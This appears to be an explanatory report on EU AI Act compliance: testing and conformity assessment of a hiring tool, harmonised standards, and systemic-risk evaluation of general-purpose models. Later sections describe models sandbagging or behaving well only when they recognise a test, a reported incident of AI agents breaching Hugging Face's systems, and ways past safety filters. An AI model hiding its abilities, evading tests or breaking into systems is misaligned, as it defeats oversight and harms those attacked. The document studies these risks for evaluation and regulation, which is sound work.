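The experiment needed no real personal data and no judgement about who was qualified, and it isolated the effect of a name very well. But it would not detect a tool that marks down foreign degrees or career breaks, because both applicants in a pair have the same history. Finding that bias requires real applications and rates by group. The models also received neatly structured profiles and a one-line task, without any vendor's file reader, scoring code or ranking. The names were American, and a firm selling in Europe would have to test its whole tool on names and backgrounds common among its customers' applicants.

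### Declaring the results

The hiring tool met its threshold for overall accuracy but failed the other three, which covered recall in group B, the difference between the groups and performance on reformatted CVs. The firm could deal with the layout problem by narrowing the intended purpose, for instance by accepting applications only through a standard online form. Narrowing the purpose would not solve the problem with group B, because its members will apply for the jobs regardless of the instructions, so the firm has to improve the tool and test it again. Lowering a threshold after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of Article 9(8), unless the firm had a strong reason independent of those results.

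When the tool is ready for sale, Article 15(3) requires the firm to declare the tool's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that may affect performance and, where appropriate, how the tool performs for specific groups. This information matters to the employer because its applicants may differ from those in the test.

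Suppose the firm had declared the first round of results, and an employer used the tool for a popular vacancy for which only 10% of applicants were qualified. If the tool still recommended 87% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants, its accuracy would rise slightly, from 88.5% to 89.7%. Its precision would fall from 89.7% to 49%, so about half of the people it recommended would be unqualified. The employer could work this out from the true and false positive rates, but not from the declared accuracy alone.

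## Having a high-risk system's evidence assessed

Suppose the software firm has fixed its hiring tool, and the tool meets all four thresholds in a second round of tests on new CVs. Before selling the tool, the firm must put the results into its technical documentation, set up a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. It must then sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE marking, which also appears on toys and lifts. For a hiring tool, the firm does all of this itself, and no outsider has to look at the test results before the first sale.

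### The documentation and the quality management system

Under Annex IV, the technical documentation begins with the system's intended purpose and version, including how that version relates to earlier ones. The provider must explain how it built the system and how it uses any model from another company. It must also describe the test data and metrics, and include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

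A reader can use the dates to check that the firm set its thresholds before it tested. On the natural reading of "all", the firm has to keep the report of the first round, in which the tool failed three thresholds, as well as the report of the second. Someone who sees both can ask what the firm changed between rounds and whether the second set of CVs was new.

Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for this file. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended that option to somewhat larger companies and required notified bodies to accept the form.

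Article 17 requires the firm to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for everything from design to dealing with the authorities. These must specify which tests the firm runs before, during and after development, and how often. The hiring firm's policies might require it to test results for each group again whenever an engineer changes the model's instructions, and name a person who can stop a release.

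An assessor needs to examine both the firm's quality management system and the product's test results. The quality management system is only indirect evidence about the product, because a firm with exemplary procedures can still sell a tool that misses a quarter of the qualified applicants in one group. Good test results are little evidence of what the firm will do when the tool's behaviour changes next year.

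### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 sets out three assessment routes, and the provider's route depends mainly on why the system is high-risk. Systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include those for hiring, education and credit scoring, follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17 and uses the technical documentation to check whether the system meets the requirements. It also checks that its development process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation.

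No notified body takes part in internal control, and the hiring firm cannot choose another procedure, as *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains. Its four authors work at DAkkS, the German body that accredits testing and certification organisations. The firm may still pay a laboratory for a second opinion, and a cautious employer might ask for one, but the Act gives it no special status.

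#### Biometric systems

Point 1 of Annex III covers biometrics, which would include a system that compares faces on a stadium's cameras with photographs of banned fans. The provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself). Otherwise, the provider must use a notified body under Annex VII. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

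The notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. Under Annex VII, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where its work requires this, remotely if appropriate. It may also require the provider to supply further evidence or carry out further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can request access to the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

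Suppose the stadium system's provider tested it only on sharp, well-lit photographs. The notified body could ask for a new test on footage from evening matches, with separate error rates for different skin tones. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which for an Annex III system lasts at most four years before renewal.

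According to the European Commission's copy of Annex VII, the notified body carries out periodic audits after certification, has access to the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, and may run additional tests on the systems it has certified.

A notified body can assess only the kinds of system for which a national authority has designated it. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council introduced a list of codes for specifying these kinds, with separate codes for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Other codes cover the underlying technology, including one for generative AI. When the same corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and a biometric system built on it, the AI Office is responsible for any third-party assessment, and the Commission must delegate the work to a notified body.

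#### Regulated products

Products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, follow the assessment procedure in those laws. That assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements, so a maker of diagnostic software does not need a separate procedure.

Most of these laws use procedures from a common set, known as modules A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer checks its own product. Under module B, a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and under module H, it audits the manufacturer's quality system. Some laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards in full. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

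Notified bodies designated under these product laws can also assess the AI requirements if their designation included a check of certain criteria, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This arrangement doesn't cover Section B of Annex I, which includes cars and aircraft. Lawmakers are to write matching requirements into the laws for those sectors. The 2026 amendment also moved machinery to Section B.

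| System | Procedure | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool, or any other system in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometric system that fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Any other biometric system | Annex VII | A notified body |
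| Product under Section A of Annex I | The product's own procedure, with parts of Annex VII | Usually a notified body |

A system that belongs under both Annex III and Section A of Annex I follows the product procedure.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act leaves the technical detail of its requirements to harmonised standards, which the Commission asks the European standards organisations to write. CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards institutes, are writing the standards for the AI Act. The Commission explained in a reply published by the European Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

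If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has cited, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. Authorities can still find the system in breach, but they have to show why. A published standard that the Commission has not cited carries no such presumption, though it may be good engineering advice.

Only EN 18286, on quality management systems, has a recorded citation among the AI Act standards in the table below. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the Act. The prefix "prEN" in the table marks a draft.

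| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Published in July 2026, cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In preparation |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, mid-2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft; comments closed in January 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, mid-2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft |

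The entries for risk management, logging and cybersecurity come from iTeh Standards' catalogue (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026; *prEN 18229-1*, 2026; *prEN 18282*, 2026). EN 18286 took about a year to go from public draft to citation. At that pace the Commission could cite several of the others during 2027, before the duties for Annex III systems begin that December, but the earlier delays are a reason not to count on it.

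#### What EN 18286 covers

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, part of which iTeh Standards reproduces, defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. It has chapters on verification and validation, data management, suppliers, changes to the system and monitoring after sale. An annex describes how to consult affected people about their fundamental rights. A firm that already has a quality system under another standard can add to it instead of building a separate one.

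Following EN 18286 should help the hiring firm show that it meets Article 17, as the Estonian standards body EVS explains in *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026). However, the European Commission's standardisation request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the system, and not Article 17. The 2026 amendment also refers to a presumption for providers' obligations, so lawmakers seem to assume that one is possible. Either way, the standard creates no presumption that the tool is accurate, robust or unbiased.

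This also affects the stadium system, whose provider can use internal control only if it applies standards for the requirements on the system itself. EN 18286 is not enough for that. Until the Commission cites the remaining standards or adopts common specifications, the provider must use a notified body. The German technology association VDE describes another planned standard, prEN 18285, that would list the types of evidence a notified body should expect for each requirement.

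#### Working without cited standards

Until the other standards are available, a provider relies on its own arguments to show that its system meets the requirements. Annex IV requires it to list the harmonised standards it has applied and, where it has applied none, to describe in detail how it met the requirements. The hiring firm would explain why it chose its four thresholds, how it collected the CVs and why its panel's judgements were a fair measure of who was qualified. The firm can use methods from the drafts, from international standards or from published research, but none of these gives it a presumption of conformity, and a draft can change before publication.

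The standards will settle some partly political questions, such as how a provider should look for discrimination. In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a position paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) object that large companies dominate the standards committees, while civil society groups often have only observer status. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a harmonised standard. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

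### The dispute over self-assessment

Lawmakers put hiring, education, welfare and policing in Annex III because AI can seriously harm people's rights in these areas, yet the providers of most of these systems do their own assessments. Berendt and colleagues argue that self-assessment contradicts basic principles of independent oversight. They cite a Rotterdam system for detecting welfare fraud, which disproportionately targeted people on low incomes, and the applicant-screening software of the US company Workday. They write that internal checks did not detect or disclose the harm in either case.

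The Workday example is weaker than they suggest. In 2025 a US court allowed an age-discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, but it did not find that the software discriminated. Neither system had been assessed under the AI Act, so the two cases are better evidence against voluntary checks than against self-assessment backed by legal duties and fines.

Berendt and colleagues want mandatory, repeated outside audits of high-risk systems and a central register of the results. This would not require a new law, because Article 43(6) already lets the Commission extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to points 2 to 8 of Annex III through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could gain business from such audits. Berendt and colleagues concede that an outside audit can't guarantee that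 a system is safe.

#### Procedures borrowed from product law

Jacobs and colleagues direct most of their criticism at the assessment of regulated products. Most of the laws in Annex I predate the AI Act, and lawmakers chose their procedures for physical hazards and production processes. Inspecting one specimen works well for a helmet, because later helmets should be the same. But an AI system may behave unpredictably, or become more biased as it learns from its users. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that an assessor must also examine how the provider deals with such changes, and must keep checking once the system is in use.

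Under the original Article 43(3), some products could pass assessment through an examination of the AI system, without any audit of the provider's quality management. The Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have added that audit but removed the guaranteed examination. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that a provider using module H could then have passed on the basis of its procedures alone. The final text, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, requires the audit, the examination and continuing surveillance, which resolves this part of the criticism.

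A product's AI is high-risk under Annex I only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment, and lawmakers may have written that law without considering the risks AI adds. Most custom-made medical devices need no such assessment, even in some of the riskiest classes. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software for diagnosis or treatment decisions that could cause death if wrong. Such software can fall outside the high-risk requirements altogether, which they think lawmakers probably did not intend.

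Their other surviving objection applies to the hiring tool. Internal control is a one-time assessment, with no equivalent of the periodic audits in Annex VII. The firm must monitor its tool after sale, but no outside body regularly checks whether it does.

#### The reply from EU product law

EU product law generally makes manufacturers responsible for their products and reserves outside assessment for cases where the risk justifies the burden. The manufacturer knows the design best and remains liable if the product causes harm. According to recital 125 of the Act, lawmakers also limited outside assessment, "at least in an initial phase", because professional certifiers have their experience in product safety and AI systems pose different risks.

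The Act also provides for checks after sale. A market surveillance authority can demand the technical documentation and the data sets, and it can obtain the source code if this is necessary and other checks have proved insufficient. National equality bodies can get a provider's documentation through the same authority. The authority can order the provider to correct the tool or withdraw it from the market, and fines for breaching a provider's duties reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A firm that signs a false declaration therefore risks being caught and penalised.

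This reply is less convincing for hiring than for most products. When a lift fails, people notice, and an investigator can start from the accident. A qualified applicant screened out by the tool usually gets the same silence or polite rejection as other unsuccessful applicants, so few complaints will reach the authority. The authorities are also untested, and member states were late in setting them up.

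The rules on standards are even harder to defend. A biometric provider, like the makers of some regulated products, may assess itself only if it follows harmonised standards in full, while the hiring firm assesses itself whether or not any standards exist. It can choose its own thresholds, measure its tool against them and approve the result, and in 2028 it may still be doing so without a cited standard on accuracy or bias. Extending Annex VII to hiring would allow a notified body to challenge those choices, but it would also require enough notified bodies with the right expertise.

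### The declaration, and what follows it

Once the assessment is complete, the firm draws up the EU declaration of conformity. In it, the firm identifies the system, states that it complies with the Act, and names any harmonised standards and notified body involved. The firm issues the declaration under its sole responsibility, and someone signs it on the firm's behalf. The firm can then display the CE marking in the software's interface. It must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

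Before the first sale, the firm also registers itself and the tool in the EU database for Annex III systems. The public entry includes the declaration and the instructions for use, which contain the declared accuracy figures. It does not include the test reports, so an employer or a rejected applicant can see what the firm claims but not most of the evidence for it.

The technical documentation must also contain a plan for monitoring the tool after sale. The amendment by the European Parliament and Council gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on such plans, including a template. A useful plan would compare the hiring tool's recommendations with later assessments of the same applicants, group by group. Employers could process ethnicity data for this comparison under their own Article 4a permission and send the firm only totals.

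If monitoring shows that the tool no longer meets the requirements, the firm must correct it, disable it or take it off the market. The firm must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the tool could count as one.

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The firm expects the model company to replace its model from time to time and could describe these replacements in advance, along with the tests each new model must pass. It is unclear how broad such a plan may be, but a promise to test "any future model" would leave the assessor with very little to examine.

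The completed assessment therefore supports only the firm's claim that this version of its tool meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 when employers use it to score applicants for junior office jobs from CVs in English or German. Neither the declaration nor the tests behind it cover other uses, such as ranking candidates for finance director.

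## Evaluating a general-purpose model for systemic risk

Article 55(1)(a) requires the company whose model processes the CVs to evaluate that model using standardised protocols and documented adversarial testing. The evaluation has to cover systemic risks across all the model's uses, not just the screening of applicants for junior office jobs, because customers use the model for thousands of other purposes and a few people will try to use it for crime.

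Few standardised protocols exist so far. A network of public institutes to which the EU belongs completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice only in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute). Most of the available detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). A provider that has signed it, known as a signatory, works through six steps:

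1. identify the systemic risks that could stem from the model;
2. write scenarios in which each risk becomes real;
3. gather relevant information from outside the model;
4. evaluate the model;
5. model the pathway from the model to the harm;
6. estimate how probable and how severe the harm is.

The steps can overlap, and a surprising test result may lead the provider to revisit its scenarios. A signatory must complete the whole process before it places a model on the market. During development, it also runs lighter tests at points fixed in advance, for example each time training compute reaches a certain level. These tests need not meet the quality rules for a full evaluation.

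A signatory must test more than the version the public will use. In the Code, "the model" normally includes the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. A thief or a careless employee could release a version without safeguards, so the signatory needs to know what it can do.

### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever it built the model for:

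- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model helps to bring about an attack or accident with such weapons or materials;
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence: the model makes large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks possible, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation: the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

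For weapons and cyberattacks, the Code describes the risk as the model significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or significantly increasing the damage they could do. Testers therefore have to know what attackers can already achieve without the model when they assess these risks, but not when they assess loss of control, which does not require an attacker.

The provider must also search for other systemic risks. It starts from the types of harm named in the Act's definition of systemic risk, lists candidate risks, and checks each one against the rest of that definition. A candidate is more worrying if, for example, the harm spreads faster than anyone can respond, is irreversible, or could be set off by a handful of people.

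In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the Code's first draft, the AI model hosting company Hugging Face objected to the original list of risks. It feared that the listed categories would absorb so much effort that providers would neglect risks with better recent evidence behind them. It also criticised handling such risks entirely at the level of the model, without regard to context. The final text partly addresses the second criticism by requiring providers to consider the software around a model as far as they can foresee it. The first objection still has some force, because a provider that finds no risks beyond the four compulsory ones must describe its search to the AI Office but decides for itself that there are no others.

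### Scenarios and outside information

Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk and leaves their number and detail to the provider. A scenario such as "someone uses the model to make a biological weapon" is as hard to test as the purpose "helps recruiters find talent". A tester needs to know who the person is, what they already know, what equipment and time they have, and what they must achieve.

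In a more useful scenario, a person with no laboratory training would work alone for two months, with the internet and the model, to learn the techniques for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. A scenario with a trained biologist would need a separate test, because a biologist can spot wrong answers and ask better questions.

Under Measure 3.1, the provider then gathers information that is not tied to its own model, from sources such as scientific literature, incident records, expert interviews, forecasts and studies of competing models. The provider must use this information to shape the tests. Its main use is to find the steps that are difficult without AI, because helping with a step most novices can already manage changes little.

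*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which leading models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. These results appear to be a warning for the laboratory scenario, but the paper also points out that such tests leave out manual skill and the difficulty a beginner has in knowing what to ask.

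### Choosing what to measure, and how

Measure 3.2 covers a model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its surroundings let it do, such as run programs or reach the internet) and effects.

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows why a provider needs to examine more than capability. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached Hugging Face's computer systems, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and also chaired one of the Code's working groups, named three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: the system has a goal that people did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and its surroundings do not stop it. These correspond closely to propensity, capability and affordance. A capability test could have established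 that the agents were able to break into a system, but not whether they would try without permission or whether their test environment would hold them.

The Code names a range of methods and lets the provider choose among them. The main ones differ a good deal in what they can establish:

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Whether the model has the knowledge to solve written problems | Whether a person could act on the answers |
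| Task-based tests | Whether the model can complete a piece of work by itself, such as finding a flaw in a program | Whether it would attempt the work unasked, or succeed against people who are defending the target |
| Red-teaming, in which testers search for ways to make the model misbehave | That a particular failure is possible | How common the failure is, or that no other failure exists |
| Human uplift studies | How much more people achieve with the model than without it | What later models, or more skilled users, would achieve |
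| Simulations | How the model behaves over many steps in a situation too dangerous to create | Whether it behaves the same way when the consequences are real |

Question sets take few resources to run, so a provider can use them on every new version. If a model scores badly despite serious efforts to get its best performance, that is quite strong evidence that it could not guide a novice through harder practical work. A good score is much weaker evidence that it could. Question sets are therefore useful for ruling out risks early, and the Code allows signatories to use less advanced methods where those methods can conclusively exclude a systemic risk.

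Uplift studies measure how much a model improves what people can do, so they are the most direct evidence for scenarios in which a person misuses the model. They are also slow and expensive, and they don't measure the risks from a model that acts by itself. Providers need simulations and long autonomous tasks to assess those risks.

A provider can also check whether its evaluations work. Researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to have a bad trait, creating what they call a "model organism", and then see whether their usual evaluation detects it. If it doesn't, a clean result on an ordinary model is very weak evidence that the trait is absent. Every signatory must also include open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody predicted.

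### The quality rules

Appendix 3 of the Code sets three conditions for a rigorous evaluation: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test itself. Small samples and confounding variables can threaten it, as in any experiment, but some threats are specific to AI. If the test questions were in the model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization. If the tester counts every refusal as a wrong answer, a model that can answer but declines to will appear less capable than it is. Testers therefore have to read the model's responses as well as add up the scores.

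External validity is how well a test result holds outside the test setting. The Code suggests that providers use varied test environments and document how they differ from the real world. For example, a model may break into a practice network easily because nobody is watching the alarms, and the provider should record that difference.

Reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results using the same data, code and conditions. Publishing the materials for weapons-related tests is awkward, so a provider may give them securely to the AI Office instead.

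Reproducible results can still be hard to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that providers use different methods, baselines and formats for biological evaluations. If one company compares novices who have a model with novices who have the internet, and another compares its model's answers with experts' answers, the AI Office can't tell which model gives more help. GovAI wants providers to report this help, known as uplift, in a standard format.

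*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) takes the complaint further. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and the paper argues that nobody compels them to disclose that they made these choices. This is only partly true for signatories, who must tell the AI Office in their Model Report how they ran and scored each evaluation and how they drew out the model's abilities. But their description of the chosen method need not mention a stricter test that they considered and dropped.

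A rigorous evaluation also requires a team that combines technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Under the Code, 20 working days is a suitable period for most evaluations. The team needs enough computing power to repeat its runs, and suitable access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Independent external evaluators must normally carry out tests too.

### Drawing out what the model can do

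A model's score depends heavily on how the tester uses the model. A model may fail at a task when it has one attempt in a plain chat window, but succeed when it can search the web, run code and correct its own mistakes. Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out a model's full range of capabilities. It includes writing better instructions, allowing more computing time for each answer, training the model further, and adding scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan and use tools.

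The Code sets two minimum levels for elicitation. Elicitation must at least match what the misusers in the scenario could manage, so a scenario about a skilled criminal group needs skilled testers. It must also match the expected use of the model, including the tools and software that customers are likely to connect to the model, so a company that expects customers to build agents cannot rely on results from a chat window.

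A model can seem safer than it is if the tester makes too little effort. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may mean either that it can't or that the tester didn't find out how to get it to. Suppose a model completes a task in 5% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt has a 5% chance of seeing it succeed, but a misuser who can recognise a working result may try 50 times. If the attempts are independent, the misuser's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

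A laboratory with a large budget might elicit more from a model than any beginner could, which would overstate the risk in a scenario about beginners. This error is less dangerous than underestimating the risk, because the provider can treat the result as an upper limit. The possible overstatement is still worth recording, since it could lead the provider to withhold useful features unnecessarily.

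### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect when they are being tested, and the Code lists this ability among the possible sources of systemic risk. Such a model may perform below its real level in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. In a propensity test, it may behave well only because it has detected the test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the real situations that give it an opportunity, but in only 0.5% of those it takes for tests. If it recognises 90% of the provider's tests and treats the rest as real, the provider will see misbehaviour in about 1.5% of them (0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10%), roughly a seventh of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

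Test recognition is a worse problem than ordinary under-elicitation. More effort by the tester usually reduces under-elicitation, but more tests of the same kind will not reveal that the model behaves differently when tested than in normal use. The Code requires techniques that minimise the risk of deception during evaluations. A provider might train the model to do its best on a dangerous task, examine its internal activity and written reasoning, or build tests that are hard to distinguish from normal work. None of these methods proves that the model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests.

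Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says the limitations of its assessment include that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes, and may have stronger hidden capabilities. A provider that relies on a model's good behaviour in tests should say how much of its conclusion would still hold if these possibilities were true.

### Adversarial testing in the two sets of rules

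When a model has a dangerous capability, the provider may still release it with safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Adversarial testing then has to establish whether the safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Under Appendix 3.3, the provider must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

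How thorough this testing needs to be depends on how much the provider's case relies on the safeguards. If a model clearly lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, getting past its safeguards adds little risk. If it has the knowledge and only a filter prevents misuse, the results of testing that filter may decide whether the release is acceptable. The average block rate is a poor summary of those results, because a filter that stops 99% of ordinary dangerous requests can still fail every time for a person who has found one reliable way past it. Testers therefore also want to know how much skill and time a breach would take.

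A test for systemic risk checks whether a user, who may be a paying customer with every right to use the model, can get it to perform a dangerous task competently. This differs from testing a high-risk system against the attacks named in Article 15(5), which are attempts to make the system do its job badly, such as by tampering with training data or hiding instructions in a CV.

The Act puts adversarial testing of models in Article 55(1)(a), with evaluation. Nolte and colleagues place it under Article 55(1)(d), the duty to protect a model and its infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Their reading has some basis, because the recital on cybersecurity also mentions the circumvention of safety measures. But a company that treated adversarial testing only as a security matter might focus on theft and intrusion and neglect what an ordinary user can get the model to do.

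The two tiers overlap on security. Nolte and colleagues infer that the "cyberattacks" in the rules for models include the attacks named in Article 15. They also ask whether the "adequate" protection required for a model is a lower standard than the "appropriate" level required for a high-risk system. It probably isn't, since the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions of the Act each use one word for both.

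The rules differ more clearly on robustness. Nolte and colleagues find no explicit requirement that general-purpose models withstand accidental faults, such as noisy data or a change in the kind of input. The company behind the CV-reading model is therefore not expressly required to run anything like the hiring firm's reformatting test. The Code lists poor reliability as a possible source of systemic risk, but a provider would have to connect it to one of the large-scale harms.

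### From test results to an estimate of risk

A provider needs more than test scores to estimate risk. Under Measure 3.3 it has to set out the steps by which the model's abilities could lead to harm. Under Measure 3.4 it then estimates the probability and severity of that harm. It may express the estimate as a rating such as "moderate", a combination on a grid such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or numerical probabilities and sums of money.

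The pathway can matter as much as the score. Suppose a scenario has three steps, and a novice with only the internet has a 20% chance of completing the first. The chance of completing the second, having got that far, is 10%, and for the third it is 30%. The chance of completing all three is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.6%. Different models could change it as follows:

| Help from the model | Chance of completing all three steps | Increase |
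|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | – |
| Each step becomes 1.4 times as likely to succeed | 1.6% | 2.7-fold |
| The same, but no help with the second step | 1.2% | 2-fold |
| The first and third steps improve as before, and the second rises to 50% | 5.9% | 10-fold |

The second step is the bottleneck, so a model that removes it raises the chance of success far more than one that helps a little with every step. A provider that reports only the average improvement per step would miss this. To calculate the expected harm, the provider also needs estimates of how many people would try and how much damage a success would do, and tests of the model don't supply either figure.

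Evidence gathered after release can fill some of these gaps. The AI Office raised the subject with signatories on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of their taskforce. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that participants discussed how information on real-world use and behaviour could support risk assessments and complement pre-release tests. Suspicious requests, for instance, could give a company some idea of how often people attempt the first step of a scenario. But there would be little such data on rare and catastrophic events, and a careful attacker would try not to appear in it.

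### A biology evaluation from scenario to conclusion

The trial by Hong and colleagues comes close to a complete test of the laboratory scenario. It was an independent study, not a provider's evaluation under the Code, but a provider could use the same design.

#### The design

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour class on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with language models blocked.

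The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The main question was how many participants would complete all three.

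The trial had strong internal validity. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders and advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The companies' safety classifiers, which filter dangerous content, were off, so the trial measured how much the models helped without that protection.

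#### The result

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The models made no significant difference to the core sequence. On the cell-growing task alone, the difference was significant among regular attenders but fell just short of statistical significance among all participants. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 stages across the four tasks after the introductory one, and for 21 of them, more people in the group with models reached the stage.

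The trial doesn't show that AI fails to help novices make viruses. The ratio between the two completion rates was 0.79, but its 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit a large reduction in success as well as a large increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would require about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

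Combining all the tasks in one statistical model gave an estimated improvement of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it makes a very large average effect look unlikely.

#### What a provider could conclude

In mid-2025, access to leading models probably gave novices modest help with separate laboratory tasks, but the trial found no sign that it let many more of them complete the core sequence. The results were much less alarming than those of the written tests. However, the trial covered only part of the pathway. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. A provider would need other evidence on these points to estimate the risk of the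 whole scenario.

Elicitation is harder to judge. Forty percent of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, which an experienced user would probably have done. This may be realistic for a scenario about untrained people. But the participants could not study at home and stopped after eight weeks, while a determined person could continue for a year and get much better at using the models.

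The result also may not hold for later models. Assembling DNA was one of the main obstacles, and the models often made mistakes in the design work it required. A newer model that makes fewer of them may remove this bottleneck, and the chance of completing the sequence could then rise much faster than an average improvement would suggest. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology tools have already reduced such errors, and they warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

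By September 2026, at least one provider had judged its own model differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. These findings are compatible with the trial, which tested older models on people with less background, but they mean that a provider could not cite the trial as evidence that a 2026 model is safe.

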